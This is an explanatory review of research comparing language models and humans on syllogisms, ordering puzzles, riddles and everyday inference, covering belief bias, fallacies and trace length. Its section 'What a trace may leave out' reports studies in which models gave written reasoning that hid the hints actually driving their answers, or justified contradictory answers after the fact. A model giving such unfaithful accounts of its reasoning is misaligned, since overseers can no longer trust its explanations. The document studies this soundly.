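| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 | 31.6 | 23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 | 28.0 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62.0 | 41.2 | 20.8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6 | 57.7 | 12.9 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.0 | 82.5 | 12.5 | 2 |
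| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 99.6 | 92.1 | 7.5 | 1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.4 | 97.5 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 | 1.4 | under 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 99.2 | 0.9 | under 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 | 0.8 | under 1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 75.5 | 83.4 | −7.9 | −10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7 | 75.4 | −13.7 | −25 |

The estimates are needed because the two groups contain very different shares of valid arguments. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 items in the "agree" group are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that always answered "incorrect" would score 78 per cent on the "agree" group and 26 per cent on the "conflict" group, a gap of 52 points, without considering the conclusions. The imbalance arises mainly because the study counts conclusions with invented words as unbelievable.

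Llama 3.2 3B came close to always answering "incorrect", accepting only 16 per cent of the valid arguments. That tendency alone would produce a gap of about 43 points, so most of its published 47-point gap isn't evidence of belief bias. The gaps for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are nine or ten points larger than their answering tendencies would produce, which is better evidence. Gemma 3 27B may be biased too, because it accepted so many arguments that its negative published gap should have been even further below zero. The four models with gaps under two points had almost no belief bias by either measure.

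*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) avoids this problem by calculating the effect of believability separately for valid and invalid arguments and then averaging the results. When it answered without writing out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B accepted all the valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 61 per cent of those with implausible ones. Its average bias was 35 percentage points. By the same calculation, the people in the 1983 experiments by Evans, Barston and Pollard had a bias of 47 percentage points, though on different syllogisms.

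The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over the arguments a model judged valid and subtracted the average for those it judged invalid. Adding the result, called a direction, to the model's internal numbers pushes the model towards "valid". The researchers found a direction for "true" in the same way, using single statements.

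The directions for "valid" and "true" were similar, scoring between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The direction for "valid" had little similarity to the directions for two unrelated judgments, such as whether a request is harmless. Adding or subtracting the direction for "true" could reverse a model's judgment of whether an argument was valid, and the direction for "valid" could reverse its judgment of whether a statement was true. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed one thing and observed the effect on the other.

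Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the bias from 35 to 10 points in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21 to 1 in Qwen3-14B. Yet across the models, the two directions were about as similar as before. The overlap can therefore bias a model's answers, but it doesn't determine by how much. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training text, in which valid arguments usually have true premises.

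### Errors that match human fallacies

According to erotetic theory, people commit some fallacies because they answer a question too soon. In the card puzzle, the reasoner thinks Sally's king settles which alternative is true and forgets that John might have a queen.

This account also explains why reversing the premises can help. If the reasoner learns about Sally's king first, there are no alternatives yet to drop. The premise about Mary and John then introduces both alternatives, and no later premise removes either.

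Richardson and colleagues used a computer version of the theory to generate 383 problems, each with a predicted fallacy. They asked 38 models what followed from the premises and told them that the answer might be nothing. On average, 40.6 per cent of a model's answers were logically correct. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the published example prompts told them to answer immediately, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do with time to think.

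Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their errors were the predicted fallacies. The correlation between rating and this share was a modest 0.36. It concerns the kind of error rather than the number, so it doesn't mean that better models reason worse.

Reversing the premises significantly reduced the fallacies in 27 of the 38 models. It corrected 68 per cent of GPT-4.5's fallacies and 50 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but only 20 per cent of Gemma 3 27B's. Some of these answers would probably have changed even if the models had been given the premises again in the original order, so the percentages may overstate the effect of reversing them.

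One of the paper's examples also fits the explanation poorly. Gemma 2 9B was told first that reality warping is matter-moving or precognition is space-bending, and then that reality warping either is or isn't matter-moving. It wrongly concluded that reality warping is matter-moving. It avoided the error when the premises were reversed, although the theory predicts the same fallacy in both orders. The reversed version also used a different subject, so the order wasn't the only change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same error on a problem about a moon and an asteroid, with the premises in the supposedly safer order.

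Another example shows why a grader should ask which invalid step did the damage. The small model Phi-3 Mini had to reason about two imaginary materials, voidite and darkonium. These were the clues that mattered:

- Voidite is electrically insulating, or else voidite is not self-repairing and darkonium is not radioactive.
- Voidite is self-repairing.

Voidite must be insulating, because the other alternative is false. Nothing follows about darkonium, but Phi-3 concluded that it is not radioactive and gave a nine-step explanation.

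Richardson and colleagues blame the third step, in which the model identifies voidite with an unnamed self-repairing thing mentioned in another clue. That step is invalid, since the clue could refer to something else, but the rest of the explanation doesn't need it. The damaging error is in the fourth step, and correcting the third would not remove it. The fourth step uses voidite's ability to repair itself as a reason to accept the first clue's second alternative, when that ability rules the alternative out.

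### Explanations that don't fit the answers

A wrong answer can come with a fluent explanation made mostly of true statements. Jo sorted the failed car wash answers into three kinds. About 70 per cent treated the question as one about distance, and about 20 per cent added other reasons for walking, such as saving fuel. In the remaining 10 per cent, the model noted that the car had to be at the car wash and still recommended walking. One answer told the user to drive the car through the wash bay on arrival. In the first two kinds, a grader who checked each statement separately might find nothing false. The error is in the inference, because "you should walk" doesn't follow from "walking is easy and saves fuel" if walking leaves the car at home.

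A right answer can also have an irrelevant explanation. Wunderlich reports that Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro correctly answered "drive", but with the explanation that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. Even if that were true, it would apply equally to a trip to buy a gift card, which doesn't require taking the car.

Jo's follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, counted how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned that the car had to be there. The 20 runs with one of the long product prompts divided as follows.

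| | Mentioned that the car must be there | Didn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended driving | 2 | 4 |
| Didn't clearly recommend driving | 5 | 9 |

Only two of the six right answers included the reason that makes them right, and five of the seven responses that mentioned the reason did not reach the right answer. A program sorted the responses by matching phrases, so it may have misclassified a few. Even so, marking only the answers or only the explanations would have been misleading.

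Jo thinks the long prompt caused such mismatches by telling the model to begin with specifics. One response opened with "Short answer: Walk." and only then correctly stated that the car was needed. Reasoning before answering doesn't always prevent a mismatch either. Horrocks describes a run in which DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its reasoning trace but then finished with "walk".

### What a trace may leave out

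Phi-3 also gave its answer before its nine steps. A language model writes from left to right, so those steps can't have produced the answer. They may resemble the internal calculation that did, or they may be a justification made up afterwards.

Steps written before the answer can be misleading too. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* describes three studies of this problem. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models hints that favored a wrong answer, for example by making "A" the right option in every worked example. The models often followed the hints and wrote plausible reasons that didn't mention them. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent.

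Also in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short and asked for the answer immediately. If the answer is the same without the later steps, those steps probably didn't determine it. On most of the tasks, the answers of larger, more capable models depended less on the written reasoning.

In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful explanations without planting any hints. They asked models which of two things was larger, or came first, and then reversed the question. Some models answered "yes" both times and gave a reasonable-looking argument each time. Rates of this after-the-fact justification were between 7 and 13 per cent in models then in commercial use. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so a tester can use the same check on ordering puzzles by asking whether A finished before B and, in a separate run, whether B finished before A.

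These studies tested older models, so their rates may not apply to current ones, but the gap they found affects any grading of written steps. An invalid step means the written argument fails, even if the model found the answer some other way. If every step is valid, the answer follows from the clues, but the model could have remembered the answer and then written a proof of it.

With some models, the tester can edit a trace and have the model continue from there. In the apple puzzle, the tester could replace "C, A, B" with "B, A, C" partway through. If the model goes on to place D and E after C, the written order influenced its answer. If it returns to C, A, B, D, E without comment, it probably got the answer from somewhere else, such as the original clues or its memory of the puzzle. Testing it on the boat-race version, in which the old answer is wrong, would help to distinguish between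 these sources.

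## Why a model can be right where a person is wrong

A model that gives the correct order of the apple eaters may be reproducing an answer from the web. If it worked the order out, something else must explain why it succeeded and a person with the same clues failed. Researchers have looked for explanations in how models and people work through a problem, how long they keep working on it, and what models learn in training.

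### Remembered ranks and chains of clues

Most people have never compared a windmill with a toaster, but they can say at once that the windmill is larger because they have a rough idea of the size of each. Nobody already knows when D finished an apple, so a solver has to link all four clues to find out whether C finished before E.

Russin and colleagues, who use the windmill example, argue that people and language models both have these two strategies. Comparing remembered ranks takes one step, however far apart the items are. The memories are imprecise, so neighboring items are easier to confuse than distant ones, and accuracy should rise with distance. Following a chain takes an extra step for each link, and any step can go wrong, so accuracy should fall with distance.

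The table illustrates the contrast with invented figures. It gives the percentage chance of a right answer if each remembered rank is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one place, and each link in a chain is right 95 per cent of the time.

| Places apart | Comparing remembered ranks | Following a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 95 |
| 2 | 92 | 90 |
| 4 | 99.8 | 81 |
| 6 | over 99.9 | 74 |

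Psychologists have long called the pattern in the middle column the distance effect, and have found it in people and other animals. To look for both patterns in the same people, Russin and colleagues had 40 participants learn one ordering of seven items, with feedback on their answers. The participants then took one test on the familiar items, with no useful clues, and another on new items, with the clues on the screen. As distance increased, accuracy rose for the familiar items and fell for the new ones. Participants also took longer to answer questions about longer chains of new items, but distance had no clear effect on their response times for familiar ones.

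Language models showed the same reversal. For familiar items, the researchers asked about real orderings, such as countries by population, without giving any clues. For new items, they gave clues about which of two named people was taller, then asked about pairs farther apart in the order. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance on the familiar items and fell with distance on the new ones. The researchers also let models write out their reasoning and measured how many tokens each one needed to reach 90 per cent of its best accuracy. In 18 of 19 models, new items needed more tokens than familiar ones, and longer chains needed more than shorter ones. Two earlier studies had found that accuracy rose with distance even when the clues were in the prompt, so the reversal may depend on details of the test.

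Interventions inside one model, Qwen3-32B, give stronger evidence that the strategies are separate. Erasing the part of its internal numbers that encodes an item's rank in a familiar ordering made the model worse on familiar items, but it could still reason from clues. Attention heads are the parts of a network that bring in information from elsewhere in the text. Switching off the 32 heads that had focused most on the relevant clues made the model worse at reasoning from clues but hardly changed its accuracy on familiar items. In a loose parallel, a 1999 study found that patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex could not put names in order when the clues came in a scrambled sequence.

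The two strategies can also conflict. In a second experiment, 99 people read eight statements about the weights of nine animals, such as "The horse is heavier than the dog", and had to answer according to the statements. The statements matched the animals' real weights for 49 people and followed a shuffled order for the other 50. People did worse with the shuffled order, especially when the right answer contradicted what they knew about the animals. When models answered immediately, they too were more accurate with true statements than with reversed ones in 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject. More reasoning raised their accuracy on the reversed statements in 98 of the 110.

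A model can be right where a person is wrong if the person answers from general knowledge while the model works through the puzzle's clues. The opposite can happen just as easily when the model answers at once and the person takes time.

Training doesn't automatically teach a model to follow chains. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks only on neighboring pairs from orderings of seven images. In one version the ordering never changed, so the network could store it in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This network did better than chance on pairs it had never compared, and its accuracy was higher for pairs farther apart in the ordering.

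In another version, each problem had a new ordering and the prompt contained the clues. The network learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its label. It did well on neighboring pairs but couldn't link them, and it succeeded on more distant pairs only when one of the items was at the top or bottom of the order. Those pairs can be solved without linking clues, because an item that wins its only comparison must be at the top.

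The copying network's answers were consistent with its training. Questions about neighbors don't show whether a relation is transitive, and some relations, such as "beats" in rock, paper, scissors, aren't. Networks of this kind did learn the inference when Geerts and colleagues included distant pairs in the training. Russin and colleagues found a related effect when they varied the training. Their networks relied on remembered ranks after training on a few frequent orderings, but got better at following clues when the training included many conflicting orderings. Developers now train models on large numbers of different puzzles, which should favor chaining.

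### Writing the steps down

If people and models both follow chains, they may differ in how well they keep track of the steps. To produce a token, a language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can complete before it answers. Russin and colleagues suggest this is one reason models that answered immediately did worse on longer chains. Each token in a reasoning trace gives the model another pass through the layers, and earlier results stay in the text. In MIT News' *The cost of thinking* (2025), the neuroscientist Andrea de Varda says that models needed "more space" for the computations hard problems require.

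A person with paper can also keep earlier results in view, so this advantage comes from writing rather than from the model as such. Writing also helps a solver consider more than one case. In the married-person problem, Jack is married, George is not, and Anne might be. A useful trace works through both possibilities for Anne, and having both results written down makes it easy to see that the answer is "yes" either way.

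Memory is probably not the main reason that people miss this problem, because two short cases aren't much to remember. It would matter more if three people of unknown status stood between Jack and George, each looking at the next. There would then be eight cases, which is a lot to work through mentally but only a few lines in a trace. (There is also a shortcut. Going along the line from Jack, the first unmarried person must have a married person looking at them.)

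A model that writes a trace won't necessarily split the problem into cases. It might just as well write, "We don't know whether Anne is married, so the answer cannot be determined." Training can make the model more likely to check both cases. According to MIT News, reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers and so strengthens whatever led to them. A model that has often been rewarded after checking both cases should tend to check them again. This could reasonably explain success on the married-person problem, but testing it would require comparing models before and after such training. A tester could also ask people to write out both cases and see how much of the gap between people and models remained.

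### Time and tokens

People who answer the married-person problem in two seconds have probably not checked both cases. Response times show roughly where people slow down, and several studies have compared these times with the length of models' reasoning traces.

De Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with colored grids. The models used more tokens on problems that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between human response time and token count averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type and was 0.97 between the averages for each type. The higher figure is based on only seven points and mostly shows that grid puzzles take longer than sums for people and models alike. The lower figure is more informative about individual puzzles.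 Among problems of the same type, differences in human response time account for about a third of the variation in token count (0.57² = 0.32).

Hu and Wang repeated the comparison with two open OpenAI models on six tasks, including syllogisms and 84 problems of transitive inference. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and hardly changed when they raised the models' effort setting. But on some tasks the setting hardly changed the length of the traces either, so this was a weak test of whether more thinking makes a model more like people. They also describe an earlier finding that the average correlation with human times was 0.64 for models that had learned through rewards, but 0.34 for models that had learned by imitating those models' traces. Imitating traces apparently doesn't teach a model which problems need more careful reasoning.

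Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, had 120 people and eight models choose the better of two explanations for events in a short story. These items have no formal structure that shows which ones are hard. Longer items take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing people's response times with the models' token counts. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, the only model without a thinking mode, to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. The models and people also tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5 per cent of the time on the items that DeepSeek-R1 solved, but 47.8 per cent on those it missed.

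The match doesn't extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested people and models on invented words that look like real ones. o4-mini used more tokens on the items that slowed people down, but this pattern didn't hold for reasoning models in general.

Critics have also questioned what the match means. According to Hu and Wang's account of the debate, Vankov and colleagues found that a model can write a long trace for 2 + 2, and concluded that trace length may reflect a learned habit of wordiness. Dujmović compared birds and cars to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that they had found a regularity in behavior and were not claiming that people and models use the same algorithm. On that reading, the match shows that the same problems are often demanding for people and models, but it doesn't explain why one of them gets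 a particular problem right.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' traces were longer when they failed. Wang's interpretation is that some people give up early on a hard problem, while models often continue without making progress.

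On relational problems, the type closest to ordering puzzles, people who answered correctly took about 50% longer than people who answered incorrectly. The models made only five to eight errors each on these problems. Their correct traces were longer than their incorrect ones in one analysis and shorter in another, so the result for models is unclear.

The human result suggests that a person may get an ordering puzzle wrong by stopping too soon. But this is only a correlation, and people who took longer may also have been more able or more interested. The public data don't identify participants, so Wang couldn't compare quick and slow attempts by the same person. Paying some people for correct answers, or telling them to check their work, would test this better.

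### Learning from people who make mistakes

Language models can make fewer errors than people, even though they learn from text that people wrote. In 2023, Eisape and colleagues tested PaLM 2, a family of Google models in four sizes, on the syllogisms from the experiment with 139 people. They told the models to think step by step. On the 27 syllogisms with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75 per cent of the time.

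The models struggled with only some of the syllogisms that people found hard. On some of the other hard ones, larger models did much better than people. One example is "some B are A, no B are C", from which it follows that some A are not C. But models of every size did very badly on the premises about artists, bakers and chemists, which mislead most people. The order of the terms affected the models even more than it affected people.

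The models' lead was also limited to the 27 syllogisms, out of 64, that have a valid conclusion. The models almost never answered "nothing follows", which is correct for the other 37. A model that solved 75 per cent of the 27 and none of the 37 would score 32 per cent overall.

A model can improve on its sources by favoring the most common answer. Eisape and colleagues note that people's wrong answers to a syllogism usually vary. Suppose 40 per cent of people give the right answer and 15 per cent give each of four wrong ones. A model that reproduced these shares exactly would be right 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the setting in the PaLM 2 study, it would be right 64 per cent of the time, because a low temperature makes likely answers more likely. The researchers then took the model's most probable answer, as estimated from 30 samples, which in this example would almost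 always be the right one.

A vote among people would raise their score in the same way, so part of PaLM 2's lead may come from comparing its vote with the answers of individual people. Voting can't help when most of the answers contain the same mistake, which fits the models' failure on the artists and bakers puzzle.

Models also learn from text that its writers had time to correct, such as the books, code and mathematics in PaLM 2's training data. A logic textbook explains why the tempting conclusion about the artists is wrong, whereas a participant in an experiment just picks an option. Reinforcement learning then removes the need to imitate anyone, because it rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have given them.

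Later results fit this account. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, a 2023 study of OpenAI's models, found that earlier models made intuitive errors like people's, but that these errors disappeared in ChatGPT. By 2026, when Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh asked models to judge 160 syllogisms, several got nearly all of them right, including the invalid ones, so they did not have PaLM 2's difficulty with rejecting a conclusion. Developers changed the models' size, data and later training together, so these results don't show which change was responsible for the progress.

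### Solving a riddle and checking its answer

People get stuck on some problems that require little memory and few steps. In one riddle, Alex is Bobbie's blood relative and Bobbie is Charlie's, but Alex is not Charlie's. How is that possible? Alex and Charlie could be Bobbie's parents. People tend to picture all three in one bloodline, and so treat "blood relative" as transitive when it isn't. Psychologists call riddles like this stumpers, because a misleading picture keeps the simple answer from coming to mind.

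In *Decoding Stumpers*, Goldstein, Havin and colleagues (2023) tested four OpenAI models on 76 riddles called stumpers and gave 81 people one riddle each. People solved 38 per cent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 58 per cent, and two older models averaged 30. The researchers then asked both groups to choose between a right and a wrong solution to each riddle. People who had solved their riddle always chose correctly, and those who hadn't did so 64 per cent of the time. The models averaged only 41 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

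The newer models were better than people at solving stumpers but worse at checking solutions. The evidence that people can recognize a solution they couldn't find is fairly weak. The percentages correspond to 29 of 76 people solving their riddle and 30 of the other 47 choosing correctly, and guessing would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time. People had also just spent time on the riddle, while the models saw the two solutions without their own earlier answer. The models' below-chance scores suggest that something about the wrong solutions, or the way the question presented them, led the models to choose wrongly.

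Memory may have helped the models solve the riddles, which came from a collection published in 2021. When the riddles were given new names and wording, the success rate of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell from 58 to 43 per cent. The new wording may also have been less clear, and Goldstein and colleagues didn't test it on people.

Looking for tricks could also explain part of the models' lead. Fascendini and colleagues describe a study in which children aged three to seven gradually learned to tell stumpers from questions with a plain answer. A model that treats every riddle as a trick question would do well on stumpers without making that distinction. It would fail when the trick was missing, as most of the models in the Riddle Riddle study did on the altered riddles.

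All four models in the stumpers study predate thinking modes, so their poor checking doesn't show how well current models check answers. It is also easier to check a proposed order against the clues of an ordering puzzle than to judge the solution to a riddle.

### The dispute over pattern matching

Some researchers argue that models only match patterns, producing what usually follows similar text without working out what the problem requires. Their main evidence is that models often solve one version of a problem and fail another with the same structure, as GPT-4 did with Alice's brothers and sisters. Fascendini and colleagues, following Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, add that a correct answer shows that a process can produce it but is little evidence of what that process is.

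In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested whether people are any more consistent than models. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios and asked which of two words best filled a gap. In one scenario, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either "warmer" or "colder". People and models did well on this version. When the soup was on the table instead, the expected answer was "colder", but both often chose "warmer".

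People averaged 71 per cent on the whole set, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 87. The items that people found hard were mostly hard for the models too, and details that should not matter affected both. For example, 79 per cent of people said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1 per cent said the same of stew.

To check whether people were just careless, the researchers tested a second group and later repeated the questions each person had missed. The correlation between first and second attempts was 0.60, and people often wrote justifications for their wrong answers. Random slips would not repeat so often. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They argue that if inconsistency showed that models don't really reason, it would show the same about people. In an earlier experiment by Lupyan,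 people who could state the rule for even numbers still sometimes mistook 798 for an odd number.

Inside the models, some attention heads responded mainly to details, such as whether a painting or a mountain was north of Ali. Others responded mainly to structure, such as whether it was north or south. Switching off the detail heads made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the structure heads had far less effect. So the models represented the structure, but their answers resembled people's mostly because of the detail heads.

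The scenarios don't have provable answers, though, which weakens the claim that people were making errors. Soup on a table gets colder only if it starts out warmer than the room. A reader may also assume that the stove matters because the story mentions it, and that the stew is on its way there. When fewer than 1 per cent of people give the expected answer, the rest are at least as likely to have understood the story differently as to have reasoned badly. People who understood it differently would do so again on a second attempt, so the retest can't show which explanation is right.

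The evidence from inside the models also explains their resemblance to people better than it explains their success. The model that matched people best, gemma-4-12b, was right only 61 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were less like people because they avoided many human mistakes. The researchers couldn't examine how these two models did this, but think they may have learned to form abstractions that suit the task while still using pattern matching.

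Other evidence supports the view that models can reason. In the experiments by Russin and colleagues, models needed more tokens for longer chains of new facts, and did worse without the attention heads that process the clues. A model that only recognized a puzzle's wording should not depend on the clues in this way. Arthur argues that shared errors are also evidence against memorization, because a model that had memorized the items would get nearly all of them right. The errors rule out complete memorization, but a model could still have memorized some answers.

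The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Background knowledge helps with everyday scenarios but not with an ordering puzzle about strangers. Studdiford and Lupyan themselves say that people find syllogisms and other formal problems hard because these require abstraction, and often need diagrams or written procedures to solve them. They also accept that a person can step back and notice a mistake.

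### Which explanations can hold together

A solution can combine pattern matching with valid reasoning. A model may have been trained on so many problems like the married-person one that it starts by supposing Anne is married, but every step it then writes can still be valid. Human experts may work similarly, recognizing the kind of puzzle and then carrying out the deduction.

Most of the other explanations can also be true at once. Training can teach a model to follow chains of inference and check cases, and a written trace gives it room to do so. A person may lose track of a clue, stop early or answer from general knowledge. A tester therefore has to change one condition at a time to see how much each contributes.

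| Possible explanation | A test | Expected result if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The model keeps better track of its steps | Give people paper | People improve, mostly on longer chains |
| People stop too soon | Tell people to consider every possibility | People improve even on short puzzles |
| General knowledge misleads people | Replace familiar items with invented names | People improve where the clues had contradicted their knowledge |
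| The model favors the most common human answer | Use puzzles on which most people make the same mistake | The model makes that mistake too |
| The model remembers the answer | Change a clue so that the answer changes | The model gives the old answer |

Favoring the most common answer could help a model with a syllogism that people get wrong in different ways, but it can't explain a correct answer to the married-person problem, because the most common human answer to that problem is wrong. A model that gets it right must have learned from something other than typical answers, such as a published solution, explanations of similar problems or rewards for correct reasoning. If the model also solves versions with a different structure and a different answer, it is less likely to be relying on a remembered solution.
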